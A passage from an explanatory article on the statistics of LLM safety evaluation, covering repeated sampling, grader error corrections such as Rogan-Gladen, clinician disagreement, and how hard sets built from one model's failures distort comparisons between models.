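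Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 replies. Some of these requests moved only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen merged those two labels, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. When he merged partial help with compliance instead, the share fell to 17.8%. Some of the remaining variation comes from the grader, which occasionally gave different labels to identical replies.

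For Llama 3.1 8B, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of requests whose label changed across five seeds from 5.1% to 23.6%. Labels can change even at temperature 0 because small rounding differences in the hardware can alter a reply that is supposed to be deterministic.

Stability also varied with the kind of request. Requests that involved copyright were by far the least stable. For 89% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Fifteen prompts can't establish much, but an average over all harmful requests is clearly a poor guide to how stable the replies to crisis prompts are.

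Larsen also asked how often a single answer matches the majority label of all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, with all temperatures pooled, it matched 92.5% of the time. Three pooled answers raised the agreement to 95.1%, and ten raised it to 97.8%. At a fixed temperature, a single answer was compared with the majority of five, and it matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen advises drawing at least three answers per prompt. He then refines this to one at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling across temperatures. The figures for high temperatures are weakly supported, because the majority of five answers always matches itself, so the data can't show whether five are enough.

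A bigger problem is that a majority verdict measures what the model usually does with a prompt rather than how often it fails. If a model gives a suicidal user a dangerous reply 40% of the time, the majority verdict on that prompt is "safe", and more answers only make the verdict firmer. In the Beta example, the model gives a bad reply 10% of the time, but only 1.5% of prompts get a bad reply more than half the time. An evaluator who took the majority of very many answers per prompt would therefore report a failure rate of 1.5%. With three answers per prompt, the reported rate would be 5.7%.

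The 7.5% of single answers that disagree with the majority are fair samples of what users would get, so they are not errors for the purpose of measuring harm. Averaging single answers over enough prompts gives the correct failure rate. Collecting three answers per prompt is reasonable advice if the evaluator averages them. A majority vote makes sense only if the product itself generates several replies and shows the user the one that wins.

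Testing at temperature 0 can hide failures in a similar way. If each prompt in the Beta example always produced its more likely outcome, the measured rate would again be 1.5%. Greedy decoding actually picks the most likely token at each step, not the most likely outcome, so the measured rate can be too high or too low. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this may turn random variation within prompts into fixed differences between them, which repeats can't average out. Wang saw this on a coding test, where the shares of noise within and between prompts changed between temperatures 0.2 and 0.8 but the total stayed about the same. An evaluator should test at the temperature that users get.

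### Average rate, any failure and worst answer

With several answers per prompt, an evaluator can summarise them in at least three ways. The average failure rate estimates how often a reply is bad. Any-failure-in-*K* is the share of prompts with at least one bad reply among *K*. For a prompt with failure probability *p*, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

Worst-of-*K* is for graded scores. The evaluator takes the lowest score among each prompt's *K* replies and averages these scores across prompts. Unlike any-failure-in-*K*, it measures how bad the worst reply is. With pass-or-fail grading, the two measures contain the same information.

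Any-failure-in-*K* rises as *K* grows, while the average changes only by chance. In the Beta example, any-failure-in-*K* is 10% with one answer, 23% with three, 58% with twenty and 80% with a hundred, for the same model on the same kind of prompt. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that use tools, reports this measure as Fail@k and finds that it rises with repeated runs for every model. A rise is almost guaranteed, because an extra run can add a failure but never remove one. Only the size of the rise is informative, and the measure can't be interpreted without knowing *K*.

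In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models that their developers had trained to be safe. For each request they collected one greedy answer and *K* = 10,000 answers at temperature 1, and an automatic grader decided which were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
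|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, five of the 313 requests looked unsafe when judged on one deterministic answer each, and about 230 (74%) did when judged on 10,000 random answers each. One safe answer is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe, though the model may still give harmful replies very rarely. A request with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 10,000, so the 74% figure is compatible with a tiny average rate. The figure is also reliable only if the grader is extremely accurate, since a grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe replies would flag 63% of requests even if every reply were safe. Angell and colleagues go on to estimate the failure probability of each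 request with a method that needs far fewer samples.

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful replies to more. To see how the order can reverse, suppose model A always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the others, while model B fails 1% of the time on every prompt. B has the lower average failure rate, 1% against 5%. But with six or more answers per prompt, B fails at least once on a larger share of prompts than A does. With 100 answers per prompt, that share is 63% for B and 5% for A.

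Which model is safer depends on who is asking. People in crisis don't resend a message to try to get a bad reply, so the average failure rate matters most for crisis prompts. Multiplying that rate by the number of such messages gives the expected number of bad replies. Someone who wants dangerous information can keep asking and needs only one reply that complies. For requests that a model should refuse, any-failure-in-*K* is therefore the more relevant measure, with *K* set to the number of attempts such a person might plausibly make.

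Mixing up these measures can make repeated testing look more revealing than it is. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on 90 prompts at temperature 0, first with three answers per prompt and then with 100. In the first test, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.989. In the second, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences in reliability.

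Extra answers can't be the main reason for the gap, though, because they make an average more precise without pushing it up or down. Part of the gap comes from how failure is defined. A reply that sidesteps a harmful request without openly refusing it gets half marks in the score but counts as a full failure in the failure rate, and 14% of Gemma's replies did this. With half-mark scoring, Gemma gets about 0.88 on the 100-answer test, still ten points below its first score. Chance in the three-answer test would account for less than two of those ten points, so something else, such as the grading, probably differed between the tests. If only harmful replies count as failures, the failure rates are 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

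Broadwater's results are more useful for deciding how many answers to draw. The estimates changed little beyond 20 to 50 answers per prompt, in line with the variance formula. At the prices Broadwater paid, generating and grading 50 answers to each of 225 prompts would cost about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three answers each.

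## Grader errors when failures are rare

More prompts and more answers make a score more precise, but they don't correct the grader's mistakes. Two numbers describe these mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. Both terms come from medical testing, where the test looks for disease instead of failures.

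Suppose a model gives 10,000 replies in a slice and 0.5% of them are real failures. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, which sounds good. On average it produces these verdicts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable replies | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The observed failure rate is 2.4%, nearly five times the true one, and only 18% of the flagged replies are real failures. If *f* is the true failure rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

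observed rate = Se × *f* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *f*).

When *f* is small, the second term dominates. A model that never failed would still score 2.0%, and a model that failed half as often as this one would score 2.2%. The grader's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because 98% of its verdicts are right, even though a grader that passed every reply would be right 99.5% of the time.

Specificity may be lower than 98% in practice. The validation study for *VERA-MH*, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, compared 1,350 pairs of ratings, each with one rating from a language model and one from a clinician (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026). In 53 pairs (3.9%), the model rated a reply as having high potential for harm and the clinician did not. If the clinicians were correct, the model's specificity was about 96% at most. In another 61 pairs, the model missed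 a high-harm rating that the clinician had given.

In practice, very few of a grader's flags may be real failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the automatic graders at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, those graders flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of the flags. On a set of synthetic test cases, only 24 of 4,002 flags (0.6%) were real failures.

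### Correcting the observed rate

If the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity, the equation for the observed rate can be solved for *f*. Collecting the terms that contain *f* gives

observed rate = *f* × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp),

and therefore

*f* = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that act as graders. In the example it recovers the true rate exactly:

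(0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 / 0.88 = 0.5%.

However, the correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the evaluator enters 97.5% instead of 98%, the estimate is −0.07%, an impossible rate. Entering 98.5% gives 1.06%, about twice the true rate. An error in the sensitivity matters far less, since entering 80% instead of 90% gives 0.56%.

Evaluators have to measure specificity on replies that humans have labelled. With 500 acceptable replies, its standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 500), or 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the failure rate they want to estimate. The variance of the corrected rate adds up all three sources of uncertainty:

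Var(*f*) = [ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *f*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − *f*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here *o* is the observed rate among *n* graded replies, and humans have labelled *m*₁ failures and *m*₀ acceptable replies. With 10,000 graded replies, 100 labelled failures and 500 labelled acceptable replies, the standard error is 0.73 points, and the specificity term accounts for 94% of the variance. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to decide how to divide the human labels between the two kinds of reply. In this example, about 99% of the labels would have to go to acceptable replies to minimise the variance.

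Human labels give a more precise estimate of the failure rate when used directly than when used to correct the grader's estimate. If humans labelled 500 random replies, the standard error would be 0.32 percentage points, less than half that of the corrected estimate. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 5,000 labelled random replies. The corrected estimate would need about 25,000 labelled acceptable replies for the same precision, even with an unlimited number of graded replies.

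Medicine has the same difficulty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The specificity estimate came from a validation study with only 32 HIV-negative people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

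Edwards and colleagues also stress that sensitivity and specificity must carry over from the validation data to the main study, which may not happen with language models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same grader mark biology answers from two models. The grader's Se + Sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one model's calibration for both could reverse the models' ranking and give a confidence interval that excluded the true value. In a safety slice, a much smaller mismatch would be enough to distort the comparison. If two models both fail 0.5% of the time but the grader's specificity is 98% on one and 97% on the other, their observed failure rates are 2.4% and 3.4%.

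Sensitivity can also vary with the type of failure. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to pick the better of two answers. On 245 hard items, the best model was right 89.7% of the time overall, but only 59.2% of the time when the worse answer left out something important. Guessing would give 50%. Replies to people in crisis are often bad because they leave something out, such as asking whether the person is safe. A grader's sensitivity to replies that give out dangerous information would be a poor guide to how many such omissions it catches.

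A grader that flags nothing may still have missed failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, found that the grader caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. According to the paper, a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. Once human labels have established the grader's sensitivity (Se), the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/(*n* × Se) for *n* replies with no flags. If the grader flags none of 300 replies, the limit is 1% for a perfect grader and 5% for one with a sensitivity of 20%.

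### Deciding which conversations belong to the slice

The same arithmetic applies one step earlier, when a classifier searches real traffic for conversations in the slice. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania are about as rare as that disease.

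Suppose 100 in a million messages show the signs a classifier looks for. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the classifier would flag 90 of them, along with about 1,000 messages that don't show the signs. Only 8% of the flagged messages would be correctly flagged, and the apparent prevalence would be about eleven times the real one. For suicidal ideation or intent, which is five times as prevalent, 31% would be correctly flagged at the same sensitivity and specificity.

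Messages wrongly included in a slice of safety-critical cases can make the measured failure rate too low or too high. If only 8% of the slice is real cases, and the model fails on 5% of those and never on the others, the measured rate is 0.4%. But if the grader requires every reply in the slice to mention a helpline, it will fail many sensible replies to ordinary messages, and the measured rate will be too high. Reviewers can find both problems by checking a sample of the slice by hand.

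Missed conversations are harder to deal with because they probably differ from the ones the classifier finds. A classifier tends to miss users who only hint at their distress, and the model being tested may miss the same hints. Suppose the model fails on 2% of the conversations the classifier finds and on 30% of the tenth that it misses. The true failure rate is 4.8%, but the rate measured on the conversations it finds is 2%. Random sampling isn't a practical way to find the missed cases, since the psychosis example has only 10 among roughly 999,000 unflagged messages. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the relevant conversations. That is the right choice for measuring a failure rate, because reviewers can remove false positives later but never see the conversations the classifier missed.

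### When clinicians disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 model replies in serious mental health situations for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If each reply has a correct label and clinicians make independent mistakes at the same rate, 74% agreement would mean that each clinician is wrong about 15% of the time, which is thirty times the 0.5% failure rate in the example. Agreement would probably be higher on a random sample of replies, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations and most ordinary replies are easier to judge. But even if humans mislabeled only 1% of replies, there would be twice as many wrong labels as actual failures.

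Much of the disagreement among clinicians is systematic, so adding more clinicians would not average it out. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models on eight factors. They used a shared rubric, but their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

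In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their ratings. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. A reply that immediately directs the user to a crisis line could be good by one standard and poor by another. An average of the three ratings reflects a standard that none of them holds. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, but their disagreement shows that a slice can have several defensible failure rates. An evaluator should report the rate under each reviewer's labels, or at least state which standard the labels follow.

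### A safety test that allows for grader error

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, ask a narrower question than what the failure rate is. They want to know whether it is below a chosen limit, and to keep the chance of wrongly approving a model at about 5%. The estimator behind their test is Rogan-Gladen again, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. The procedure has four steps:

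1. Humans label a small random set of replies, and the grader marks the same replies. This gives estimates of sensitivity and specificity.
2. The evaluator converts the limit *t* on the true failure rate into a limit on the grader's observed rate, *t*′ = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × *t*.
3. The evaluator lowers *t*′ by a safety margin to allow for chance. The margin is 1.645 × √( *t*′(1 − *t*′)/*n* + *t*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ ), where the three terms are again the uncertainty in the observed rate, the sensitivity and the specificity.
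4. The grader marks a large set of *n* replies. The model passes if the observed rate is below the lowered limit.

For example, suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25%. Humans label 100 replies and find 20 failures, the grader's estimated sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the grader then marks 10,000 replies. The limit converts to a flag rate of 30%. With a margin of 5 points, the model passes if the grader flags fewer than 25% of its replies, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate below 18.7%. With the 100 human labels alone, the model would pass if its failure rate in that sample were below 17.9%, so the grader helps only a little in this case.

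The error guarantee is weak when failures are rare. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of approving a model at or above the limit is at most 5% plus terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, 1/√*m*₁ and 1/√*m*₀, but they don't give the size of these terms. A thousand random labels at a failure rate of 0.5% contain about five failures. With *m*₁, the number of labelled failures, at five, 1/√*m*₁ is 0.45, so the theorem gives hardly any assurance. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a possible fix.

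The experiments used much higher failure rates. Wrong approvals stayed near 5% in simulations with a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, and in tests on two collections of toxic comments and a set of chatbot replies with human safety labels. The method approved more of the models that deserved it than using human labels alone did, but only when the grader was good. A version given the grader's true sensitivity and specificity did much better than the one that estimated them from a small sample.

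One of their examples shows how a small human-labelled set can mislead. A toxicity classifier had a true error rate of 41%, above the limit of 30%. In a set of 25 human-labelled comments, the grader flagged all 8 of the classifier's errors but also 9 of its 17 correct answers. This gave a low estimate of the grader's specificity, which raised the converted limit on the share of flagged answers to 67%. The grader flagged 45% of the large set, so the classifier passed. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of the error rate from the same figures is −17%, an impossible value that would have revealed the problem.

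Feng and colleagues also derive when the grader is worth using. With a large graded set, their test has more power than human labels alone only if

(Se + Sp − 1)² > [ *t*² Se(1 − Se)/*f* + (1 − *t*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − *f*) ] / ( *f*(1 − *f*) ).

For the grader in the running example, with a limit of 1% and a true failure rate of 0.5%, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 4.2. The grader would help only if its specificity exceeded about 99.8%. With 1,000 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, the model has a 23% chance of passing under their formula, compared with 44% under an exact test on the human labels alone.

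Prediction-powered inference avoids most of this loss. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's flag rate on the full set and on that sample. A weight makes the adjustment small when the grader is poor. This method usually beat the *Noisy but Valid* test in Feng and colleagues' experiments, and in Fiedler's simulations its intervals stayed close to 95% coverage even with weak graders. With the grader in the running example, though, it would reduce the standard error by at most 8%.

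### The choice of grader

An evaluator who uses one grader also has to consider how another would have scored the same responses. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures this with a framework called total evaluation error. The framework splits the variance of a score into parts that come from the test items, the grader model, the wording of the grader's instructions, random variation, and the interactions between them. Adding test items reduces the variance that comes from items, but reducing the variance that comes from the choice of grader requires more graders.

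Messing applied it to AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which 94% of the replies he tested were safe. Three graders marked 141 replies from four leading models, with five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Another 16.7% came from graders disagreeing about particular replies, and 12.4% from graders reacting differently to the wordings. Wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%.

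In his safety application and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected error bars are two to three times as wide. Adding items makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around one grader's opinion. In a simulation with human-preference data, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals from a single grader fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons.

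A claim that a model is unsafe 2% of the time has to account for differences between graders. But if a developer always uses the same grader and wants to know only whether it flags fewer replies than last time, those differences don't matter and Messing's interval is too wide. Three graders are few for estimating how much graders differ, although the share of variance due to graders stayed between 68% and 83% whichever one Messing left out. His framework can't be used to identify which grader is right, and it counts a mistake shared by all three as agreement.

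Rewording a grader's instructions has little effect only if the standard stays the same. A MagicSchool grader that looked for shallow answers flagged 55% of the test cases. After Rohlfs and colleagues told it to flag only clear and pervasive problems and required five runs to agree, it flagged 0.12%. In another case, upgrading the model behind a grader for factual accuracy cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day. A slice score can therefore change entirely because of the grader, so an evaluator should keep the old replies and grade them again whenever the grader changes.

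Averaging over graders is affordable. According to Messing's projections, using three graders with three wordings each would cut the standard error on AILuminate by 49%, at nine times the cost of one grader with one wording. The full design would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of one grader with one wording.

### What the remedies cost

The most reliable way to remove false flags is to have people review every flagged reply. In the running example, that means 244 reviews, which would find the 45 real failures among them. The grader's specificity then affects only the number of reviews and no longer biases the estimate. The number of failures the grader passed remains unknown.

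To estimate how many failures the grader missed, people also have to review a random sample of the unflagged replies. Five of the 9,756 unflagged replies are failures, so a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. In that case, by the rule of three, probably no more than about 0.3% of the unflagged replies, or 29, are failures. The evaluator can then conclude that the failure rate among all 10,000 replies is at least 0.45% and probably no more than 0.74%. If people instead labelled 1,244 replies drawn at random from the 10,000 and found six failures, the 95% interval would be 0.18% to 1.05%. At three minutes per reply, either plan takes about 62 hours of reviewer time, or three times that if three clinicians read each reply.

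The sample of unflagged replies is also a check on the grader. If the grader's sensitivity were 20% instead of 90%, the sample would contain four failures on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 2%. The sample must be random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method in which people check a randomly chosen 5% to 15% of items. The method's error guarantees held in simulations even when the graders were biased, made the same mistakes, or all failed on the same 8% of items. Poor graders only increased the number of human labels needed.

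Evaluators can reduce the number of flags they have to review by setting a stricter standard for flagging. MagicSchool now runs many of its graders up to five times on the same reply and flags the reply only if every run flags it. Together with softer instructions and a better choice of grader models, this cut the flags on the test set from 4,002 to 88, of which 43 were real. Most of those 43 were cut-off or malformed replies, not safety failures. Requiring agreement also lowers sensitivity. If runs were independent, three runs of a grader with 90% sensitivity would all flag a real failure only 73% of the time. MagicSchool's graders still caught all 570 failures in a synthetic set, but Rohlfs and colleagues had made those failures unmistakable, so the result doesn't show how many subtle ones the graders now miss.

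Another option is a grader that abstains when it is unsure and leaves those replies to people. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, developed one for factual questions. They run the grader on examples with known answers and record how uncertain it is about each verdict. They then set the highest uncertainty cutoff that keeps a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the error rate of accepted verdicts below a target. When the grader's uncertainty is above the cutoff, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it abstains. On one set of trivia questions with a target error rate of 20%, the best grader accepted about 45% of cases without searching. The study did not include human review of the remaining cases, so the cost of that review is unknown.

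This guarantee would be of little use in a slice where failures are rare. If 0.5% of replies were failures, a grader that confidently passed every reply would have an error rate of 0.5%, within a 1% target, but would miss every failure. An evaluator would need a separate limit on the error rate among accepted "safe" verdicts, set well below the failure rate. To show that fewer than 0.1% of those verdicts are wrong, people would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no failures.

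## What happens when prompts are chosen because models failed them

Evaluators build hard sets because good models make too few mistakes on ordinary prompts. For example, Cui and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, properly answered nearly all of the 250 prompts in XSTest, which are harmless but sound harmful. XSTest could therefore hardly show whether a newer model was better. Hard sets also need far fewer prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails half as often as another, an evaluator needs about 4,700 prompts per model when the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only about 55 when they are 50% and 25%. A developer that wants to fix a model's weaknesses also has to collect examples of them anyway.

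Whether a model fails a prompt depends on the prompt, the model, and partly on chance. A set of prompts chosen because one model failed them therefore makes that model look worse than it is, and can make its successor look better even when nothing has improved.

### Failing once and failing again

In the Beta(0.5, 4.5) example used earlier, a model's failure probability varies from prompt to prompt and averages 10%. Suppose model A answers 10,000 such prompts once each, and the evaluator keeps the 1,000 or so that it fails as a hard set. A's first answers to the hard set have a failure rate of 100%, but if A answers the same prompts again, it fails only about 250 of them.

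To see why, take a prompt with failure probability *p*. It enters the set with probability *p*, and A fails it both times with probability *p*². Averaging over all prompts gives

failure rate on fresh answers = E[*p*²]/E[*p*] = 0.025/0.1 = 25%.

The drop in model A's failure rate from 100% to 25% is regression to the mean. A handles most of these prompts well most of the time, but failed them by chance when the evaluator was collecting failures.

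Now let model B answer the same 1,000 prompts. B is exactly as safe as A, with the same spread of failure probabilities, but its weak spots are unrelated to A's. It fails 10% of the hard set, as it would any other sample. The general formula is

B's failure rate = E[*p*(B)] + Cov(*p*(A), *p*(B))/E[*p*(A)],

where Cov is the covariance, which is large when both models tend to fail the same prompts. If the correlation between the two models' failure probabilities is 0.5, B fails 17.5%. Only a model with exactly A's weak spots would fail 25%.

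So fresh answers remove A's bad luck but not its disadvantage against B. Replacing A with B would cut failures on the hard set by 60%, even though users would be no safer. Stricter selection widens the gap. If the evaluator keeps only the prompts that A failed three times out of three, A fails 44% of them on a fourth attempt, while B still fails 10%.

The size of each effect depends on how consistently a model fails the same prompts. If every prompt had the same 10% chance of failure, A would fail 10% of its own hard set on fresh answers, the same rate as on any other prompts. If A always failed one prompt in ten and never failed the others, it would still fail 100% of its hard set on fresh answers, while B would fail 10% of that set.

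### OpenAI's hard sets for sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the update with the August version on two new, difficult test sets. One covers psychosis, mania and delusions, and the other emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI built both sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. The share of compliant replies rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on the mental-health set and from 0.507 to 0.976 on the emotional-reliance set.

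OpenAI also estimated how far the rate of bad replies had fallen in real traffic, and gave figures for suicide and self-harm:

| Situation | Failure rate on hard set, August | Failure rate on hard set, October | Fall on hard set | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% | about 80% |
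| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |

OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard sets do not represent average traffic, and the same may be true of the relative changes in those rates. The mental-health set suggests that about 10% of the earlier bad replies remain, but the estimate for real traffic is 35%. For emotional reliance, the figures are 5% and 20%. The pattern reverses for self-harm, where the fall was slightly smaller on the hard set than in traffic.

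Selection alone could produce such a gap. OpenAI does not say which models' failures it used, but if the August model's were among them, the set contained more of that model's weak spots than of its successor's. Suppose A in the example is the August model, and its successor really fails 65% less often and has weak spots unrelated to A's. The successor would then fail 3.5% of A's hard set, while A fails 25% of it on fresh answers, so the failure rate would appear to fall by 86%. A real fall of 80% would appear as a fall of 92%. These figures are close to the observed ones, but the example's assumptions are invented, and an update surely shares some of the original model's weak spots.

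Regression to the mean in the narrow sense probably explains less. If every prompt had been chosen because the August model failed it, and OpenAI had scored those same answers again, the model's compliance would have been near zero, not 27% or 51%. OpenAI says it ran the August model on the new sets retrospectively, which suggests that the model generated new answers.

Targeted training could also explain the gap, and in that case the improvement on the hard sets would be real. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations and used them to teach the model and track its performance. Such training may help most on the difficult cases it concentrates on, and less on the milder ones that make up more of the traffic. The addendum also reports results for eleven older sets that OpenAI designed to be challenging, on subjects such as hate, extremism and self-harm.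 On those, the failure rate typically fell by about a quarter, with results ranging from a 58% fall to a slight rise for extremism. The update clearly did more for the two new subjects. That is consistent with targeted training, but also with selection, because OpenAI built the new sets around the failures of more recent models.

Estimates for real traffic depend on finding rare conversations and grading the replies. Grader error alone could make the same improvement look much smaller in traffic than on a hard set, because false flags distort the measured failure rate more when failures are rare. The grader from the previous section has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If real failures fell by 90% everywhere, it would report a fall of 87% on a hard set where the failure rate dropped from 73% to 7.3%, but only 62% in traffic where the rate dropped from 5% to 0.5%. OpenAI hasn't published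 the failure rates in traffic, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happened.

The self-harm figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI had tested and trained its models on self-harm for longer, which may be why the August model already complied 77% of the time and had less room to improve. But the 65% fall in noncompliant responses in traffic followed "additional safeguards" as well as the new model, so it doesn't measure the same change as the test scores.

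The data do not show which of these explanations is right. Clinicians also compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on challenging conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies, but that comparison uses a different baseline, so it doesn't help either. A better test would be to run the August and October models on the same random sample of sensitive conversations from real traffic, with the same grader. It would also help to run a model whose failures played no part in the selection on both the random sample and the hard sets. If that model was no safer than the August model on the random sample but did much better on the hard sets, selection would be the likely reason.

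### Evidence that selection distorts rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) first studied this problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used an algorithm called AFLite to make four tests of language understanding harder, with each of 18 models in turn as the "adversary". AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of random subsets of the questions, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until few easy ones are left. Phang and colleagues then scored all 18 models on every filtered set.

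Filtering with stronger adversaries produced test sets that were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, while guessing would give about 33%.

The ranking of the models changed depending on which model filtered the questions, even when Phang and colleagues excluded that model from the ranking. Part of this is noise, because when all models score between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places. On the two tests where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order.

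The penalty for the adversary itself is harder to explain as noise. Models dropped several places on the sets they had filtered, except the weakest, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. The copy that filtered the prompts and the copy that was tested were trained separately and shared only a starting point, so weak spots evidently carry over from one version of a model to another.

Phang and colleagues saw the same thing in ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote to fool a model. In the two rounds written against the model RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at chance and RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. They had only a few such tests, so this evidence is weaker than the filtering results.

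These were small classification models, but Cui and colleagues found a similar sign in chatbots with OR-Bench, their test of needless refusals. Its hard set consists of prompts that at least three models had refused. The models used for this selection were the largest or newest of their families, including Llama 2 70B. On the full collection of 80,000 prompts, Llama 2 70B refused slightly less often than the 7B and 13B versions. On the hard set it refused the most, at 96.0% compared with 87.4% and 91.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the way they built the hard set may explain this. Within most other model families, the models ranked in the same order on both sets.

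Cui and colleagues say that ensemble selection amplified the hard-set results and that the full collection is a better guide to normal use. The amplification varied by model. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full collection and 99.8% of the hard set, while an early version of GPT-3.5 went from 49% to 57%. On the hard set, Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%. Anthropic's own report also described an improvement, so the refusal rate probably did fall, but the size of the drop may partly reflect which models were used to select the prompts.

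### Disputed and mislabelled cases

A hard set also includes questions the model may have answered correctly. For MNLI and a similar test, Phang and colleagues had labels from five people for each question. When the adversary model was stronger, those people agreed less about the questions left after filtering. Some of these questions were probably difficult, others ambiguous and others mislabelled, but the researchers could not tell which were which. A comparison on the filtered set therefore depends heavily on the labels people dispute most.

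This is a serious problem for crisis prompts, because clinicians often disagree about how to answer them. If the official standard requires a helpline number immediately, a model that asks a question first will fail the prompts clinicians disagree about, and those prompts will fill the hard set. A later model that always starts with the number will then appear far safer, although some clinicians would prefer the earlier model's replies.

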